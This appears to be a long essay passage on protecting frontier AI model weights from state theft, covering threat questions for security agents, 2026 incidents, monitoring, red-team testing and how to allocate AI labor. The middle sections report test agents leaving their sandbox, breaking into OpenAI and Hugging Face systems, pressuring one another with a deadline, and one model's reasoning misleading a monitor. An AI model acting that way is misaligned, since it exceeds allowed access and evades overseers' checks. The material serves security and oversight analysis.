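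Clinton, who has written for security leaders about the risks of AI agents, recommends asking four questions about any agent: what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause if misaligned, and how well staff can observe it. The research firm Forrester relays these questions, and the table applies them to three security agents.

| Agent | Untrusted content | What it can do | Possible damage | What staff can check |
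|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw finder | Outside code and its comments | Read code and attack test copies | Hides a flaw or leaks the list of unfixed ones | Whether another model finds the same flaws |
| Alert investigator | Logs, emails and file names | Read staff records and close alerts | Clears an intruder | Whether it escalates planted cases |
| Administrator | Employees' requests | Run commands and change permissions | Opens the weights to a thief | Every command, using a separate reviewer |

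Several limits follow from the table. An agent that reads outside text shouldn't also hold powerful credentials. A separate program can hold them and act for the agent, accepting only a few types of request. Similarly, Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment. An agent that writes patches needs to know about only one flaw at a time. If a company with 400 unfixed flaws limits each agent this way, an attacker who misleads one agent learns about only one flaw.

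### What failed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and got into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did this mainly to find answers to the test.

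OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company had several chances to stop the incident. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, security staff repaired the shared service after an outage, incidentally wiping the agents' messages, but the leaders of that response didn't understand what the agents had been doing. The tests then resumed, and the agents started exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

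After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests, and on July 30 it described three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, from January. All four resulted from the misconfiguration described earlier, so no model had to break out of its test environment. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and reported that the model took unauthorized actions online.

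| Company | What failed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests | Monitoring is mandatory for tests and training in which its stronger models use tools |
| OpenAI | Early warnings didn't reach the people who needed them | Severe alerts page staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
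| OpenAI | Flaws in one shared service opened the way to other systems | Stronger isolation, so that one break-in shouldn't lead to the next |
| OpenAI | Agents kept working on tasks that may have been impossible, and trusted one another's messages | Training to stop or ask for help, and to distrust unauthorized instructions |
| Anthropic | Safety depended on a single layer, the test environment's settings | Partners must verify the settings before each test, and the instructions must state what is off limits |
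| Anthropic | It mostly reviewed a sample of test records afterwards | A filter blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person |

One episode at OpenAI resembles the recruitment of a human insider. An agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents saw the same messages and refused to take part. A state that could post messages where a developer's agents read them might get some of those agents to cooperate in the same way.

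Given the six-minute deadline, 30 minutes also seems a long time to wait for a human decision. OpenAI's long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Blocking an action before it runs, as Anthropic now does, is faster, and a false alarm does little harm when it only interrupts a test. It could do much more harm if the filter stopped an agent during an emergency repair.

Anthropic began a broad security program in April, before the incidents came to light, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access lasts until someone removes it, so an attacker who steals such an account can use it at any time.

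US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic in September that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest incident known when he wrote had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January case went unnoticed for about seven. He also complained that the company had withheld the logs outsiders would need to check its assurances. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, broad access to its records and staff for at least eight weeks, and has published the record of the most serious case.

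Both companies tested whether their current monitors would have caught the incidents.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor of models' reasoning | Would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic's new blocking filter for tests | Catches this kind of behavior reliably |
| Anthropic's filter for autonomous agents in its products | Would have blocked two of the three main incidents |
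| Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitor of models' reasoning | Missed the most serious incident and caught the others |

These results probably overstate how well the monitors work. OpenAI improved its monitor using what it had learned from the incident, and Anthropic built its blocking filter afterwards, but the next incident may look different.

The miss in the last row happened because Claude Mythos 5 kept stating in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Shlegeris had worried about monitors being misled in this kind of way, although nobody planned it here. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and network traffic couldn't be misled by its reasoning, but it would also miss the evidence that would have exposed OpenAI's agents. A developer could run both kinds of monitor and investigate when they disagree.

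## Judging whether the defense keeps pace with state attackers

The monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic built after the 2026 incidents might still miss an intelligence service that studies the defenses before it attacks. A developer can improve its patching, proofs and monitoring every year and still fall behind, because attackers use AI too. To know whether it is keeping pace, the developer needs a standard it could fail and tests that could show that it has failed.

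### A two-year standard

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a standard in a public exchange about AI safety plans. Under this standard, once AI speeds up a company's research tenfold, a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights should be 80 to 90% likely to fail over two years. By "top-priority" Greenblatt meant one of the three cyberattacks China cares about most that year, which roughly matches RAND's OC5. Soon afterwards, the company would need similar protection for its research ideas and against outsiders secretly running its models on the company's computers.

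If the yearly risk of theft is a constant *r*, the chance of avoiding theft for two years is (1 − *r*)². This is 80% when *r* is 10.6% and 90% when *r* is 5.1%, so the standard allows a yearly risk of about 5 to 11%.

The standard covers one state's effort against one developer, so the overall risk can be higher. If three developers with similar models each have a 90% chance of protecting their weights, there is a 27% chance that at least one fails, and one developer's weights may be enough for the attacker. Less ambitious operations add to the risk. If ten OC4 operations, the class below, target the developer over two years, each must have a 99% chance of failing for the developer to have a 90% chance of stopping all ten.

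Reaching SL5 wouldn't necessarily meet the standard, because thwarting "most" top-priority operations could mean thwarting 55% of them.

The two-year standard makes more sense for the whole system than for a single model. Newer models overtake any one model well before two years pass, but an intruder who stays in the network can copy each new model as it appears.

### Whether any defense could meet it

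A commenter called jbash, who used to work with formal security standards, replied that nobody can protect a file in use that well. In jbash's view, RAND's measures wouldn't achieve it and don't address several standard spying techniques. Companies also wouldn't adopt them, because that much isolation would practically shut the business down. Developers should therefore put more effort into limiting the harm after a theft.

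No public evidence settles the technical claim, because nobody has built an SL5 facility and tested it against a state attacker. RAND's experts were just as divided, and some shared jbash's view. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and armed break-ins, but RAND assumes that states have other methods its experts don't know about.

How hard the weights are to protect depends heavily on how the company uses them. RAND considers it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice, so jbash is probably right at present about models that answer the public. A model that works only inside an isolated building, behind a hardware cap on outgoing data, is much harder to steal over a network. It is unknown whether such a building could hold out with 80% probability,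 but jbash's argument doesn't rule it out.

It now seems more plausible that someone would adopt such measures. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires a network with no outside connections, and its acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. However, the draft says that these people don't necessarily endorse all of it, and helping to write a standard is far easier than complying with it.

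jbash also described a pattern that outside reviewers could look for. Clients who refused a necessary measure usually adopted an inadequate substitute and treated it as equivalent. jbash suspected the same of RAND's SL5 list, which calls for a completely isolated network but also for strict limits on that network's external connections. A reviewer can ask for every exception to the isolation, who approved it and how much data passes through it.

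Even a developer that meets Greenblatt's standard has a 10 to 20% chance of losing its weights within two years, so it also needs a plan for what to do if that happens.

### What each side brings

AI strengthens some of the advantages on each side and leaves others almost unchanged.

| Side | Advantage | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | It has the source code, settings and logs | Suppliers keep much of their code closed, and a spy can copy the developer's |
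| Defender | It can use its new models before anyone else | Other companies' models catch up within months |
| Defender | It can redesign or switch off whatever it can't protect | Researchers and customers lose speed or features |
| Attacker | One success is enough | Layers of defense force it to succeed several times, and each step risks detection |
| Attacker | It can use the same public models, or open-weight ones without safeguards | These are weaker than the best unreleased models |
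| Attacker | It can deceive, bribe or threaten staff | One person's help isn't enough where two must approve |
| Attacker | It can tap lines, compel suppliers and enter buildings | Its legal powers end at its borders, and agents abroad risk arrest |

Early access to models is the defender's advantage that AI changes most. According to *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, have historically been about six months to a year behind the leading closed ones. A developer that uses each new model to search its code for vulnerabilities as soon as the model is trained therefore has some months before a foreign intelligence service can run an equally good search with an open model. The developer loses much of that lead if a rival releases a comparable model first, or if an intruder gains access to the unreleased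 one.

AI helps less against the attacker's last two advantages. Agents can flag a strange request or a suspicious repair visit, but they can't stop a government from threatening an engineer's relatives.

### Whether elite teams were ever short of labor

If skilled labor was the main limit on the best state teams, cheap agents would make them much more dangerous. In the ChinaTalk interview, Joshua Saxe called this an open question. He pointed to Operation Aurora, in which Chinese hackers broke into Google and other US companies, and guessed it involved maybe dozens of people. RAND describes an OC5 operation as involving 1,000 people. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because RAND's figure includes people who recruit spies, enter buildings and prepare tools, and Aurora may not have been an OC5 operation.

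Total manpower doesn't seem scarce, at least in China, so any shortage would be of exceptional people. RAND cites a remark by the FBI director that implied China has a workforce of more than 175,000 hackers.

The formula used earlier for the defender's schedule also applies to the attacker. Suppose labor takes 40% of an elite operation's time, and the rest is spent waiting, for example for a recruit to be hired or a superior to approve the next step. If agents do the labor ten times faster, the operation still takes 64% as long as before. Saxe notes that human approval already slows many state operations, so governments would have to give agents more freedom to get the full benefit.

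Elite services may gain more from AI between operations than during them. Small contractors have long found software flaws for the US military, and Saxe says a government can now practically buy flaws by paying for model usage. He expects militaries to train open-weight models specifically for hacking, perhaps spending hundreds of millions of dollars. He says current models can carry out a whole attack, but not very stealthily, though that could change within a year. Stealth matters a great deal against a company that monitors its network closely.

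Saxe thinks second- and third-tier programs might benefit more than the leading ones, because agents could replace operators who take a decade to train. A frontier developer would then face more OC4 attackers. If 100 such operations, rather than ten, target it over two years, each must have a 99.9% chance of failing for the developer to have the same 90% chance of surviving them all.

### What attackers gained in 2026

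Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains some of the best public evidence on how attackers use AI. It covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

They gained labor, speed and scale:

- One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations and got into at least 14.
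- Criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rewrite the malware until they no longer did.
- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, ran agents that searched network equipment for flaws around the clock. One such effort produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

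The Chinese-speaking group also found previously unknown flaws in a major security product meant to detect intrusions. This matters for any developer whose defense depends on monitoring, because an attacker may begin by disabling the monitor.

One group of Russian-speaking criminals targeted AI developers themselves. They tricked an AI vendor's automated test environment into exposing its keys to several companies' models. They then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic says every attempt failed and the criminals never got into its own systems.

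None of the operations depended on a completely new technique, and people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

Anthropic concludes that criminals and state groups now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. The headline of Riley (2026), *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, is similarly strong. The evidence supports this conclusion for ordinary hacking, where stolen credentials and unpatched devices were enough. But it doesn't extend to the powers that separate OC5 from the rest, since a lone operator with agents still can't compel a supplier or plant an employee years in advance.

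The cases Anthropic reports probably understate what the best intelligence services can do. They include only attackers who used Claude and were caught, and a careful service would run its own model on its own computers.

### Whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more

Saxe believes that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. Software makers can use it to search their code for flaws before release, as Google has done with Chrome. AI can also watch a whole network. Even the largest technology companies used to have only dozens of people to follow up on alerts, but they could now use tens of thousands of agents. Attackers still mostly trick people or use known flaws. Saxe expects defenders to end up well ahead if they use AI fully, but says this will happen slowly in practice.

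Rescorla argues that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. Their tools are similar to those of defenders, so they are likely to find the same flaws and exploit them before defenders can install patches. He thinks Firefox is a poor counterexample because Mozilla had early access to Mythos. Instead of patching old code, he suggests using AI to rewrite it in safer languages. One company recently converted a large program to Rust in under two weeks. However, Rescorla says it is unclear whether such rewrites improve security, because people can't review that much new code.

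Saxe and Rescorla disagree largely because they have different software in mind. Saxe's best examples come from companies that control their code and have the staff to fix it. Rescorla, writing for policy makers, considers all the software a country relies on, including that of hospitals and unpaid open-source projects. A frontier developer is in Mozilla's position or better for the code it writes itself, because it has the new model first. For operating systems, network equipment and other products it buys, its position is closer to the one Rescorla describes. Neither argument covers bribed employees or tampered chips.

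Experiments that pit AI attackers against AI defenders have had mixed results. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests may be too few to show which side was ahead. The stricter test is the relevant one for a developer, because patching half its flaws wouldn't keep a state out.

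Attackers have a cost advantage when they can submit code for review. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on patches that secretly add a new flaw. Defending against these patches cost about a thousand times as much as making them, and automated defenses caught around 62%. If an attacker submits five and each has a 38% chance of getting through, there is a 91% chance that at least one does. A developer can avoid most of this by accepting code only from people and agents it can hold accountable.

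The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It adds that defenders in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools because they lack standard ways to check the tools' quality, while attackers can use whatever works. The fairest conclusion for a frontier developer is that AI probably gives it an advantage in protecting its own software, but nobody has shown that it is ahead of attackers in securing its people, hardware and suppliers.

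### Counting open flaws

A developer can check part of this with its own records. Let *λ* be the number of new flaws that enter its code each week, and *W* the average number of weeks each one survives. The average number of open flaws is then

N = λ × W.

The same rule gives the average number of customers in a shop from how many arrive each hour and how long they stay. Suppose coding agents double the amount of code a company writes, and the new code has as many flaws per line as the old.

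| Situation | New flaws a week | Weeks each survives | Open flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Code output doubles, survival time halves | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Code output doubles, only repair gets faster | 40 | 5 | 200 |

In the second row, the company repairs twice as many flaws, twice as fast, but is exactly as exposed as before. A report that mentions only the faster repairs would wrongly suggest that its exposure had fallen.

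The third row shows why a flaw's lifetime has to be measured from when it enters the code. If a flaw goes unnoticed for four weeks and takes two weeks to repair, halving the repair time only cuts its lifetime from six weeks to five. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which AI finds flaws faster than staff can fix them and further searching alone does little good. It recommends adding repair capacity, exposing less software and reducing connections between systems.

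The same number of open flaws also becomes more dangerous as attackers get faster. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) modeled a system in which new flaws, attacks and patches all speed up fourfold. The number of open flaws stayed the same, but successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When only patching stayed at its original speed, they rose to 13.23. The inputs are invented and the model treats all flaws as equally serious, but the basic point doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

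To keep the rate of successful attacks constant, the time each flaw survives has to fall by a factor equal to the growth in new flaws multiplied by the speed-up in attacks. If code output and new flaws both double, and attackers exploit each open flaw twice as fast, flaws can survive only a quarter as long.

A team with spare repair capacity can suffer far fewer successful attacks than one with just enough. In another example by Yun and colleagues, 100 new flaws appeared per unit of time. A team that could patch 100 in that time suffered 6.79 successful attacks, while one that could patch 200 suffered 0.29. A team with no spare capacity falls behind whenever many flaws arrive at once, and the backlog gives attackers more flaws to choose from.

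A low average repair time can hide flaws that stay open much longer. Yun and colleagues studied more than 4,000 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long repair times were much more common than a simple random process would produce. These slow repairs make the defender's head start less useful. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 flaws, repairs take four weeks on average, and attackers get an equally good model after 26 weeks. If repair times follow the exponential distribution that a simple random process produces, one or two flaws are still open by then. With the same average but a long tail like the one in the study's data, about 19 could still be open. A developer should therefore track the age of the oldest open flaws near the weights as well as the average repair time.

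### Testing the whole defense

Flaw counts cover only software. To test the whole defense, a developer has to let someone attack it.

Nobody can test Greenblatt's standard directly. To show with 95% confidence that a state would succeed at most 20% of the time, 14 full-scale attacks in a row would have to fail, or 29 for a 10% limit. No developer could realistically stage that many operations on the scale of OC5, so developers have to test the parts of an attack separately and give the testers some of what a state would spend years acquiring.

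| Test | What to record | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| An outside red team (hired attackers) starts with a staff account and a working zero-day | How far it gets, at what cost, and when someone notices | How easily a state could get that starting position |
| Someone plants flaws in code and altered parts in deliveries | The share found, and how long each took | Types of tampering that nobody thought to plant |
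| Mock spies apply for jobs or approach employees | What access they get, and whether anyone reports them | Threats against families, or years of patience |
| The red team tries to steal a dummy weight file | How much gets out before someone stops it | A route that the team didn't try |

Many of these tests are already in RAND's benchmarks. SL3 calls for a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the company's designs and code, and its tests also cover insider threats. SL4 adds trial thefts of weights, attempted break-ins at the company's buildings, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and testers with experience of intelligence agencies. The testers have to be independent of the security team, which would otherwise choose the attacks and judge its own work.

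Testing employees with mock spies could damage the trust that makes them report approaches from real ones. The company can tell staff in advance that such tests happen, record results by department instead of by name, and not punish anyone who falls for one. The mock spies shouldn't threaten employees, even as part of a test.

The most important result is time. Let *D* be the time until someone notices an intruder, *R* the time to shut the intruder out, and *T* the time the intruder needs to take the weights. The defense works if

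D + R < T.

A team that takes a day to notice an intruder is too late if the intruder can steal the weights in two hours, but has plenty of time if an egress limit stretches the theft to 12 days. Detection can't protect decryption keys, which take only seconds to copy.

Small numbers of tests can mislead. If monitors catch all 20 trial thefts, the company can be 95% confident only that they would catch at least 86% of similar ones. AI labor helps because agents can run thousands of digital attacks on an isolated copy of the network, though they can't run tests with mock spies or building break-ins in such numbers.

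Developers should repeat the tests after each major new model, using the same budget and starting access. The attacking model should run without its usual safeguards, as a state attacker's model would. The figures below are invented examples of the share of trial thefts that succeed.

| Attacker's model | Old monitoring model | New monitoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 8% |
| New | 45% | 22% |

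If both sides upgrade, the attackers' success rate rises from 20% to 22%, so the defense has roughly kept pace. If attackers upgrade first, it rises to 45%. The developer can test its defenses against the new attacker before anyone else has a comparable model, then use the next few months to fix the weaknesses it finds. About 50 trials of each kind are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 45%, but detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes several thousand.

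No test can reproduce everything a state can do. A private red team can't legally tap phone lines, intercept other companies' shipments or compel a supplier to cooperate. Government agencies could help by telling the red team which of these methods the agencies have seen, or by running some attacks themselves. For methods that remain untested, the red team can assume the attack worked and start with the access it would have given them.

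### What silence proves, and what reviewers need to see

According to RAND, most intrusions by groups such as state hackers go undiscovered for years, so the absence of a known theft is weak evidence of good security. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has already stolen a certain model, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard of such a theft. Hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate only from 50% to 47%.

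Finding no thefts is stronger evidence that none occurred if the developer is good at detecting them. If its monitors would have caught 80% of thefts and it has found none, a 50% chance that the weights were stolen falls to 17%. A developer can estimate its detection rate from trial thefts, though the estimate will be too high if real spies are better than the testers. Outsiders can learn from the absence of reported thefts only if the developer discloses the ones it finds.

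A rise in detected attacks is just as hard to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it could mean that AI is helping attackers or that defenders have become better at detecting attacks. So a company that reports more attempted thefts than last year may have improved its security.

Outside reviewers could judge whether the defense is keeping pace, but they usually see too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most third-party assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products. When reviewers get more access, the developer can heavily influence when they visit, what they examine and what they publish. Faisal reports that Anthropic complained that RAND had rated it without access to its internal systems. That complaint is a good argument for giving reviewers access.

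To judge whether a developer meets the two-year standard, reviewers need at least the following:

- a list of all copies of the weights, and of everyone who could reach them
- every exception to the rules on isolation and outgoing data
- the number and age of open flaws near the weights
- full results from red teams, including what management told them not to attack
- the logs of incidents, near misses and alerts that staff dismissed.

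Reviewers should choose which machines and records to examine, because a company that picks the sample can leave out its weak points without falsifying anything. They also need to repeat their review after each major new model, because attackers will be stronger than they were at the time of the previous assessment.

Thieves could use the collected material as a guide, and the reviewers would become targets. The reviewers can read it on the developer's premises, on computers without an outside connection, and take away only their conclusions. The public doesn't need the details, but it could safely learn which security level the reviewers think the developer has reached, how many trial thefts succeeded, and which kinds of attack nobody tested.

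## Deciding how much AI labor security should get

A developer that has measured its remaining risk of theft still has to decide how many agents should work on reducing it. The same agents could study how to keep AI systems safe, monitor the company's own models, or serve customers. Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI want security to come first, because a theft could ruin the rest of the safety work. Their argument is strong for the first agents assigned to security and gets weaker as more are added.

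### What it means for theft to bind first

The risk that binds first is the one that would reach an unacceptable level earliest if the developer did nothing more. Suppose the developer accepts at most a 10% chance of any one disaster. If the chance of theft would pass 10% in 2027 and the chance of losing control of its models would do so in 2029, theft binds first.

In 2024, even some of the strongest advocates of better security thought the models of the time didn't justify maximum security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that securing weights didn't matter that much yet, but would within a few years. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic and heads the nonprofit Palisade Research, said in a February 2024 talk that he expected states had already stolen some weights, but he thought the stolen models were too weak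 to cause a catastrophe.

Theft from an AI company could do more harm now than it could before. Faisal points out that an adversary who obtained the cryptographic discoveries AI companies made in 2026 could in theory read huge amounts of sensitive data. A thief who took the model behind such a discovery might be able to repeat it. But loss of control is a near-term problem too, since models also broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, and it isn't obvious which risk will become the limiting one first.

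Knowing the answer wouldn't settle how to use the next agent. The value of one more unit of labor is

value = (reduction in the chance of the disaster) × (harm if it happens).

If the main protection still missing against theft is a building that won't be ready until 2028, assigning more agents to security this month may hardly change the chance of theft. Research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, may have to start now to be ready in 2029. The next agent would then be better assigned to alignment research, even though theft is the earlier risk.

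### Carlsmith's sweet spot

In the fourth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops that can inform this choice. In one, AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, people use AI systems for safety work, which lets them safely use still more capable systems. If only the first loop benefits much from AI labor, Carlsmith expects people to end up quickly with systems they can't control, unless they hold back development.

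He calls the best time for safety work the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety greatly but can't overpower humanity given the precautions people have taken. Slowing down during this period helps more than slowing down earlier, because capable AI systems can use the extra time.

The condition about precautions matters a lot for theft, because a model that is safe on its developer's closely monitored network may be dangerous on a thief's computers, where nobody monitors it. The same weights can be in the sweet spot for one owner and past it for another. A commenter named John criticized Carlsmith for describing a single limit on how capable a model can safely be, when each developer has its own. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications to keep the framework simple. This one is central to theft, though, because the thief's limit is probably lower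 than the developer's.

Theft can also end the sweet spot early. A leading developer can spend six months on safety without losing its lead if its nearest rival is a year behind, but not if that rival has just stolen its best model.

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI labor for safety. He also lists cybersecurity, but mainly as a way to stop rogue AI systems from copying themselves or breaking into other computers.

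Carlsmith worries, in the case of alignment research, that people won't be able to tell whether the safety work AI produces is any good. This concern favors security work, because much of it, such as test attacks and machine-checked proofs, is easier to judge. Carlsmith also suggests that AI may become useful for different kinds of safety work at different times. Security could well be one of the first, in which case it makes sense for its share of AI labor to peak earlier than alignment's.

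The sweet spot may not exist at all, because AI systems might become dangerous before they are much help. It may also last only months if progress is very fast, in which case a security program that takes years would have to start before it. Carlsmith also mentions the opposite mistake of spending effort on something that slightly better models could soon do far more efficiently.

### The case for putting security first

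Safety training doesn't protect against someone who has a model's weights, because they can remove it. Ladish's group did this to Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone could download, for a few hundred dollars. Ladish also thinks people willing to steal a model are likely to be less careful with it than its developer was. Many plans for using powerful AI safely depend on precautions, such as restricting a model that might be misaligned while it does alignment research. A thief under pressure to catch up could skip the restrictions and have the model work on making AI more capable.

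Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models start to dramatically speed up progress. China could then automate its own research immediately, even if it had been far behind. He thinks a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make its most powerful systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a race with no room for safety. On this view, security preserves time for alignment research.

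Some people reply that the United States would stay ahead after a theft by moving faster in other ways. Aschenbrenner considers this too risky, because China may be able to build data centers more quickly and may be less cautious.

A company can't undo the theft of its weights, whereas it can recover from most research setbacks, for example by trying another alignment method when one fails. This makes it dangerous to wait for proof that the threat is serious before acting.

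Security also takes time to build. Ladish cites RAND's view that some of the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years, though he hopes that is wrong. Aschenbrenner also expects years of work on new hardware and data center designs. A developer that isn't ready when its models become dangerous would have to either continue without protection or stop and lose its lead.

Progress has been slow. In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. The ratings reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Both assessments are rough, but they suggest that security improved by less than one level in almost three years.

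These arguments give developers good reason to reduce the risk of theft, but they don't show that AI labor is the way to do it. The argument about lead time mostly supports ordering chips and starting construction, which need relatively few agents.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts also deserve some caution. In mid-2024, he wrote that key research breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but public evidence can't show whether he was right, because China's strong models could come from leaks, distillation or its own research.

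### Misuse by people who have permission

A model can do great harm without leaving its owner's control. Buck Shlegeris distinguishes the danger of weak groups gaining powerful weapons from the danger of already powerful people gaining far more power. For example, a company's chief executive might use AI to seize control of a country, or a government might take over the company's models and use them to stay in power permanently. The commenter jbash considers this kind of authorized misuse by far the most important risk, and says no security measure can prevent it.

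That goes slightly too far. Shlegeris includes protection against insiders among the useful measures, and the access limits described earlier can apply to executives too. In the same discussion, another commenter pointed out that a chief executive attempting a coup might need a version of the model without safeguards, because the normal version would refuse to help. Requiring several people to approve the use of such a version would make this harder. None of these measures would help much against a government that legally takes control of the company.

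People can also misuse a model when they have neither permission to use it nor its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorized group used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of the model's limited release.

If jbash is right, theft makes up a smaller share of the total danger than people who warn about it assume. But that alone doesn't make it less valuable to assign another agent to preventing theft. A developer has no reason to assign agents to a risk they can't reduce, however large it is. Authorized misuse may therefore deserve more attention from boards, legislators and courts even if it doesn't warrant more of a developer's agents.

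### Other ways for a rival to catch up

Protecting weights is worth less if a rival can get the same abilities in another way.

| Route | What the rival gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A working copy, possibly of an unreleased model | Computers to run it |
| Stolen research ideas | A method it can use for several generations of models | Computers, data and engineers to train them |
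| Distillation | Some abilities of a model it can query | Many accounts, and a model of its own to train |
| Open-weight models | A free copy of a somewhat weaker model | Computers to run it |

Distillation already happens on a large scale. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI say it is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. According to the agencies, these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, which significantly shortened their development time and reduced their costs. Moonshot AI, for example, used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

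A developer can't easily stop distillation by watching for heavy users. Lawfare recounts that Anthropic said in February that Chinese developers had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 per account. The Chinese companies also spread their requests over several providers, so the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers compare their records. The agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers.

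White House official Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But the agencies' account of the savings suggests that distillation was still working well months later. A better reason to keep protecting weights is that a rival can't distill a model it can't query. If a developer uses its best model for AI research only internally, a rival can use that model only by stealing its weights or breaking into the company.

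Leaked research ideas may be a bigger problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold saving each year. A rival that learns two years' worth of new methods can therefore reach the same performance with about a ninth of the computing power, which is close to Aschenbrenner's estimate that stolen methods could be worth a cluster ten times larger. He thinks that in 2024 protecting these ideas was already more urgent than protecting weights.

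However, protecting weights and protecting ideas overlap. A thief can learn some of a developer's methods from the weights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat good weight security as the starting point for protecting ideas. Their further measures mostly divide information among staff so that few people know the whole method. AI agents can sort documents and enforce access rules, but they can't do much to stop an engineer from revealing secrets in conversation. An extra agent may therefore do more to protect weights than ideas, even if the ideas are worth more.

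Open-weight models from China are also narrowing the gap, according to researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). If these models trail by six months to a year, as Rescorla estimates, stolen weights gain a thief at most about that much time. But if AI makes research ten times faster, six months will bring as much progress as five years at the old pace, so a short lead could be worth more than a long one is today.

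### What a thief can do with limited computing power

Stolen weights are useless without computers to run them, and running more copies takes more chips. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 copies of an automated researcher. A thief with a tenth of the chips could run only 10,000 and would probably fall behind again.

But ten thousand capable researchers are still a great help to a country that had none. The thief may also want something other than to win the race. A group that wants instructions for a biological weapon might need only one copy for a few days, and an intelligence service looking for software flaws might need a few hundred. Limited computing power therefore protects fairly well against a rival that wants to overtake the developer, and export controls on chips help with this. But export controls do almost nothing to stop someone who wants dangerous answers, because getting those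 takes little computing power.

### Money and will

Security may not be short of labor. If the problem is that companies spend too little on security, as Anne Neuberger complained in December 2026, assigning more agents won't solve it.

The measures that matter most have drawbacks besides their cost. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen lists isolated networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which could slow down the development of new models. multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that developers' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing the company down. That constraint rules out some of the most effective options.

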